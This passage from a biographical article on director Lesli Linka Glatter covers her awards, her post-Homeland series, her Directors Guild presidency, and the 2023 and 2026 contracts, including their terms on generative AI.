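| *Homeland*, "The Star" | 2013 | Nominated | – |
| *Homeland*, "From A to B and Back Again" | 2014 | Won | Nominated |
| *Homeland*, "The Tradition of Hospitality" | 2015 | Nominated | Nominated |
| *Homeland*, "America First" | 2017 | – | Nominated |
| *Homeland*, "Paean to the People" | 2018 | Nominated | – |
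| *Homeland*, "Prisoners of War" | 2020 | Won | Nominated |
| *Zero Day* | 2025 | Nominated | Nominated |

That makes nine DGA nominations, including the three wins, which matches the DGA's count. The Guild dates them inconsistently, giving 2009 for the *Mad Men* award, the year of the episode, but 2015 for "From A to B and Back Again", the year of the ceremony.

Glatter has also had nine Emmy nominations and no wins. Seven were for directing. The other two, in 2015 and 2016, were for best drama series, as an executive producer of *Homeland*. The Television Academy's *Lesli Linka Glatter* lists the eight nominations up to 2020, and the Academy later added the ninth, for *Zero Day*. In 2020, Glatter mentioned to Springer that she had not won an Emmy, though her friend Mimi Leder had. She was not nominated in 2026, according to the full list in *Emmys 2026* (Salazar, 2026).

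Most of the other published figures were correct when written or count only her directing, but a few are wrong. Post's *Zero Day* (2025) calls her a four-time Emmy nominee, though she already had eight nominations. In 2018 the Television Academy's magazine credited *Homeland* alone with six DGA nominations and two wins, but that was her career total at the time, including those for *Twin Peaks* and *Mad Men*.

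### After Homeland

Her next job was supposed to be *The Banker's Wife*, an eight-part Amazon thriller about banks that launder money for dictators. Meredith Stiehm, a *Homeland* writer, was writing every episode, and Glatter was to direct them all. She had packed four suitcases and three boxes for Budapest when the pandemic stopped production in 2020. She kept up weekly calls with the cinematographer, John Conroy, but they never got to shoot it.

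Conroy then worked with her on *Love & Death* (2023), an HBO Max series by David E. Kelley about Candy Montgomery, a Texas housewife accused of killing a friend with an axe. Glatter directed five episodes. She liked that nothing in the story was what it seemed, and told the Motion Picture Association that nobody would believe it if it weren't true (*"Love & Death" Director Lesli Linka Glatter on HBO's Deadly Sharp New Crime Drama*, 2023). She and Kelley stayed closely involved in the editing, which episodic directors usually have to hand over after a few days.

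Glatter finally directed a whole series with *Zero Day*, in which Robert De Niro plays a former president investigating a huge cyberattack. De Niro, in his first leading role on television, saw no sense in changing directors every episode. Glatter directed all six over 103 days, which she compares to making three films back to back. She filmed them together, scheduling scenes by location and jumping between episodes in a single day, so she had to keep track of where each character was in the plot and what they were feeling. She had no visiting directors to prepare for, and she alone was responsible for consistency, which had been a shared responsibility on *Homeland*.

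Glatter went back to sharing the directing of a series on *Imperfect Women*, a mystery about three friends, one of whom dies. It premiered on 18 March 2026, and Apple (2026) credits her as director and executive producer of episodes one, four and five. The point of view moves between the three women, which reminded her of Kurosawa's *Rashomon*. Episodes four and five take place around the staging of a ballet. In TheWrap's *Lesli Linka Glatter Goes Deep on ‘Imperfect Women,’ Directing in LA*, she says she was delighted to be back among dancers. But it was no longer her world, and she brought in Melissa Barak, the artistic director of Los Angeles Ballet, to choreograph.

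## Guild service, election and presidency

Glatter joined the Guild in 1985, the year of her Oscar nomination. Although she was the daughter of a union organiser, she was slow to become active in it. At a DGA women's event in April 2026, she recalled her first meeting of the Western Directors Council, one of the Guild's elected bodies, which she attended before winning a seat. Directors she looked up to sat around a big table, and she thinks Martha Coolidge was the only woman among them. Members later elected her to the council as an alternate, and she doesn't think she spoke for a year.

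Directors rarely meet at work because a set usually has only one. Glatter told Dawes that she felt she was doing the job alone before she got involved in the Guild, but now she could phone another director for advice.

By about 2000 she was on the Television Creative Rights Committee, and in 2003 she joined the National Board. According to the DGA (2021), by the time she became president she had also sat on three of the committees that negotiate the Guild's main contracts, most recently in the 2020 round, and on the leadership council of its political action committee. During the COVID-19 pandemic, which had stopped her Amazon series, she served on the committee that worked out safety rules for reopening sets. She had also been Fifth Vice-President and then First Vice-President.

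### A script on day six

Creative rights are the contract terms that protect a director's control of the work. In 2015 Glatter told Dawes which ones she thought most needed defending. Each film or episode should have one director, so a producer should not send out several units at once and have someone else put the results together. Directors also need their editing time and scripts that arrive early enough to use.

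Her example was a script that arrives on the sixth of an episode's seven days of preparation. A director normally uses that time to choose locations, cast the smaller parts, plan the shots and tell each department what to get ready. A director who first reads the script on day six has to do nearly all of that in a day or two, or accept whatever the production has already found. She still gets the seven days in her contract, but has no script to work from for most of them.

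Glatter said she understood why scripts are late, and she coped with late pages herself on the *Homeland* finale. But by then she had been on the series for years and knew its actors and crew. Late pages are harder for a visiting director who has just met everyone.

A visiting director is also badly placed to complain about a late script, because the writer is often the showrunner, who has a large say in whether she ever works on the series again. A union can raise the matter without putting one person's next job at risk. In DGA's *Martha Coolidge* (2006), Coolidge described this as the whole idea of belonging to the Guild: "an individual doesn't have to take the brunt of any conflict". Glatter had reason to agree, as she says a network blacklisted her over a failed pilot.

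### Who gets a first episode

Glatter also co-chaired the Guild's Diversity Task Force. She had come from dance, where most of her colleagues were women, and when she moved into film it never occurred to her that her sex might limit what she could do. She told Dawes she'd had blinders on, which may have helped at first, but at some point the inequality became irrefutable.

In 2015 Glatter based her argument on the Guild's latest statistics, which showed that women were only 18 per cent of the people hired to direct a television episode for the first time. Employers often said that there weren't enough qualified women. Glatter thought this was false, because the Guild had a huge list of them. Her stronger argument was that the first-time directors, who had been assistant directors, actors, writers and script supervisors, had no experience of directing episodes either, so a lack of that experience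 could not explain why more than four in five were men.

This is a good argument, though it leaves one explanation open. If most of the assistant directors and writers on these series were men, a producer who promoted fairly from among them would still hire mostly men. In that case the unfairness would be in who got those earlier jobs, and a remedy would have to start there.

Her other evidence was weaker. Women had won in four major categories at that year's DGA Awards, and she took this to show that they do really well when they "get up to bat". But if women find it harder to get hired, those who are hired may be unusually good. Their awards are a reason to doubt that women direct less well than men, but they don't show how many other women were missing out on work.

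Later in the decade, Glatter helped NBC develop Female Forward, a programme aimed at this first job. Ten women each shadowed the directors of up to three episodes of an NBC series and then directed an episode themselves. The episode was the important part because shadowing teaches a newcomer how a production works but doesn't give her a credit, and a producer choosing a director wants to see something she has directed. Glatter's own start on *Amazing Stories* had similarly combined shadowing with directing.

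Ten places could do little to change the industry's totals. The promise of an episode reached further in 2023, during her presidency, when it entered the Guild's contract with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streaming services. Under the DGA and AMPTP's *Memorandum of Agreement for Directors Guild of America Basic Agreement of 2023* (2023), most major television studios guaranteed an episode to participants in their director development programmes. Netflix joined the studios that must run such a programme, while Apple and Amazon agreed only to separate discussions about theirs. The clause rests on the same idea as Female Forward, though Female Forward may not have influenced it.

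### Election without a contest

Delegates from across the Guild meet every two years to choose its officers. On 18 September 2021, 160 delegates representing more than 18,000 members elected Glatter president by acclamation, without a contested vote. She succeeded Thomas Schlamme, her old colleague from *The West Wing*. Betty Thomas, who nominated her, said Glatter had always taken the time "to really understand how everything works". The people who ran the Guild clearly agreed on her, but with no opponent and no count, it is harder to know what other members thought.

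Glatter was the second woman to hold the post, after Coolidge, who served until 2003. When Jack Shea resigned in March 2002 after completing a round of contract talks, the National Board chose Coolidge, then First Vice-President, to replace him (DGA, 2002). Glatter was therefore the first woman to win the presidency at a convention. Six of the ten officers the delegates chose in 2021, including Glatter, were women, a great change from what she remembers of her first council meeting.

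Glatter kept working as a director, making *Love & Death* and *Zero Day* while in office. The Guild expects this of its presidents. Paris Barclay, a former president, said in 2021 that the union worked so well because working members led it. A salaried National Executive Director, Russell Hollander, headed the staff.

The delegates re-elected her on 5 August 2023, again by acclamation, and chose Christopher Nolan, the director of *Oppenheimer*, the same way on 20 September 2025. She left after two terms, which Shea had described as the Guild's tradition when he explained his own exception to it. Schlamme had also left after four years.

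### The 2023 contract

Directors in the United States do not hold the copyright in what they direct. In RNZ's *Mad Men director on coming up in the new golden age*, an interview she gave on a visit to New Zealand in 2025, Glatter explained that they get their economic rights through collective bargaining instead, usually every three years. The contract sets minimum pay and residuals, the payments for reusing a film or programme, which help directors get by between jobs.

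The talks for the 2023 contract ran from 10 May to 3 June, during the Hollywood writers' strike. Jon Avnet, not Glatter, chaired the negotiations committee of more than 80 people. His co-chairs were Karen Gaviola and Todd Holland, who had been a newcomer with Glatter on *Amazing Stories*. Hollander was chief negotiator, and Schlamme and Nicole Kassell handled creative rights in television.

It is hard to tell how much Glatter contributed behind the scenes. Schlamme renominated her that August and praised her as a champion of the members in an "extremely challenging" negotiation (DGA, 2023), but such praise is common in nominating speeches. In her own statement when the talks ended, Glatter credited Avnet, his committee and the staff, who had prepared for a year and a half.

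The DGA (2023) announced that the deal would raise pay by 5, 4 and 3.5 per cent over three years, or about 13 per cent in all. Under the contract itself, however, minimum salaries for directors of pay television drama and high-budget streaming programmes, the kind of series Glatter was making herself, rose by only 3, 2 and 1.5 per cent, or about 6.6 per cent in all.

These directors did better on residuals. The big streaming services had been paying a fixed sum for showing a programme abroad, whatever the size of their foreign audience. The new formula multiplies a base amount by a percentage for the year of exhibition and by a factor that depends on the number of foreign subscribers. By the Guild's calculation, foreign residuals at the largest services rose by 76 per cent, and a one-hour episode would now earn roughly $90,000 in residuals over its first three years.

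The contract also covered some of the creative rights Glatter had talked about in 2015. Directors of one-hour episodes for pay television and the larger streaming services gained a ninth guaranteed day of shooting, which the Guild called the first extra day in more than 40 years. They still had seven days to prepare, so a script that arrived on the sixth day would still leave them little time to work with it. On the most expensive of these series, directors also gained a paid role in editing after they delivered their own cut. The producers could give them one set of notes, and the director of a one-hour episode then had 48 hours to respond, for two days' pay.

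Assistant directors gained too. The contract lowers the thresholds at which a long day earns extra pay, for example from 14 hours to 13, which gives producers a reason to finish sooner. It does not shorten the day itself, so the gain was smaller than the "unprecedented reduction" of an hour in the length of their day that the Guild described in its summary.

The National Board approved the deal unanimously on 6 June. On 23 June, the DGA (2023) announced that 87 per cent of voters had accepted it. TheWrap's *DGA Members Vote to Ratify New Contract With 87% Approval* gave the count as 5,853 of 6,728. Turnout was 41 per cent, the Guild's highest ever for a ratification vote, but only about 36 per cent of eligible members had voted yes.

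The directors were settling with companies that the writers were still striking against, and Glatter addressed this each time she announced a step in the settlement. She said her Guild "didn't bargain in a vacuum" and that it supported the writers and the actors, who were in talks of their own. Some writers were unimpressed, especially by the terms the directors had accepted on artificial intelligence.

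### What the directors got on AI

Axios' *Hollywood attempts to set AI rules with DGA deal* called the contract the first labour agreement with specific language on AI. The terms are in an attached letter and cover generative AI, described there as AI that learns patterns from data and produces content based on them. They exclude the older software already common in visual effects.

The main protection requires employers to assign the duties customarily given to Guild members to a person covered by the contract, and the employers acknowledge that generative AI "does not constitute a person". An employer that decides to use generative AI for creative elements must consult the employee concerned. The companies also agreed to meet the Guild twice a year, with senior executives present, to discuss their current and planned uses of the technology. They separately promised regular meetings about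 what payment, "if any", directors should receive when companies train AI on their work.

The letter also gave employers the right to require employees to get consent before using generative AI, and to reject any use that might endanger a film's copyright. It was to expire on 30 June 2026 unless both sides extended it.

Critics pointed out that directors could enforce little of this. Reynolds, in *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections*, judged the terms simpler and less protective than those the writers won after a 148-day strike. Dissenters in the Guild had objected that a studio need only consult directors and could then do as it liked. It could also train AI on their films without having to pay them. Simon Pulman, an entertainment lawyer, told Axios that contracts often use the word "consultation" but "nobody can really define what it means".

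The writers' contract was more specific. Under it, AI-written text does not count as literary material. A studio that gives a writer such text must disclose where it came from and can't use it to reduce the writer's pay or credit. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require them to. The actors settled in November 2023, after their own strike, with terms including consent and payment for digital replicas of performers.

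The usual reply is that directors faced a different threat than writers and actors did. A studio could already imagine having a chatbot draft a script and paying a writer only to revise it, or scanning an actor and reusing the scan. A director has to be on set, managing the cast, the crew and the fading daylight, and Pulman thought this made an agreement easier for the Guild. Reynolds likewise concluded that the clause reserving members' duties for a person addressed directors' main concern, that they would be cut out of the creative process.

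That seems fair for work on a set in 2023. But the reply doesn't answer the complaint about training, since a company can train a model on a director's films even if the model could never direct one. It also depends on there being a set. Once software can generate usable footage, someone has to decide whether making it counts as directing, which the 2023 letter did not explicitly settle. The directors' terms were also a first attempt, made without a strike.

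### A tool and the 2026 contract

In the RNZ interview, Glatter called AI another tool for the creator, "not the creator. And it should never be the creator". She added that the Guild's contract made it very clear that "our jobs cannot be done by anyone but a human being". That claim is a little stronger than the letter, which requires a person to hold the job but doesn't prevent software from doing part of the work.

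Glatter saw copyright as a second protection. Under American law, nobody can copyright material that a machine has made by itself, and a studio has little use for a film that others may copy freely. The employers' right to reject AI that might endanger a copyright shows that they had the same worry. She called this some kind of protection "for the time being", and her caution seems right, because a film that mixes generated images with human work can still have copyright in the human part. She thought the guilds of different countries would have to take a firm stand together.

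Nolan, who had chaired the Guild's AI committee, became president nine months before the letter was due to expire. In June 2026, members ratified a four-year contract that renewed the letter and filled some of the gaps. According to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*, directors now control any AI-generated footage made for their projects, and a studio must tell a director during hiring talks whether and how it will use AI. DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026) tells members that "footage is footage", whether it comes from a camera or a computer. Employers will also pay for a programme to improve members' AI skills.

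The directors made less progress on AI training. The Miami Herald reported that a studio must now notify the Guild if it licenses a director's work to train a generative system. But the studios would not agree to share revenue from AI models open to the public. According to TheWrap's sources, the studios argued that they had not yet worked out how to make money from licensing to AI companies and did not want to bargain over hypothetical deals.
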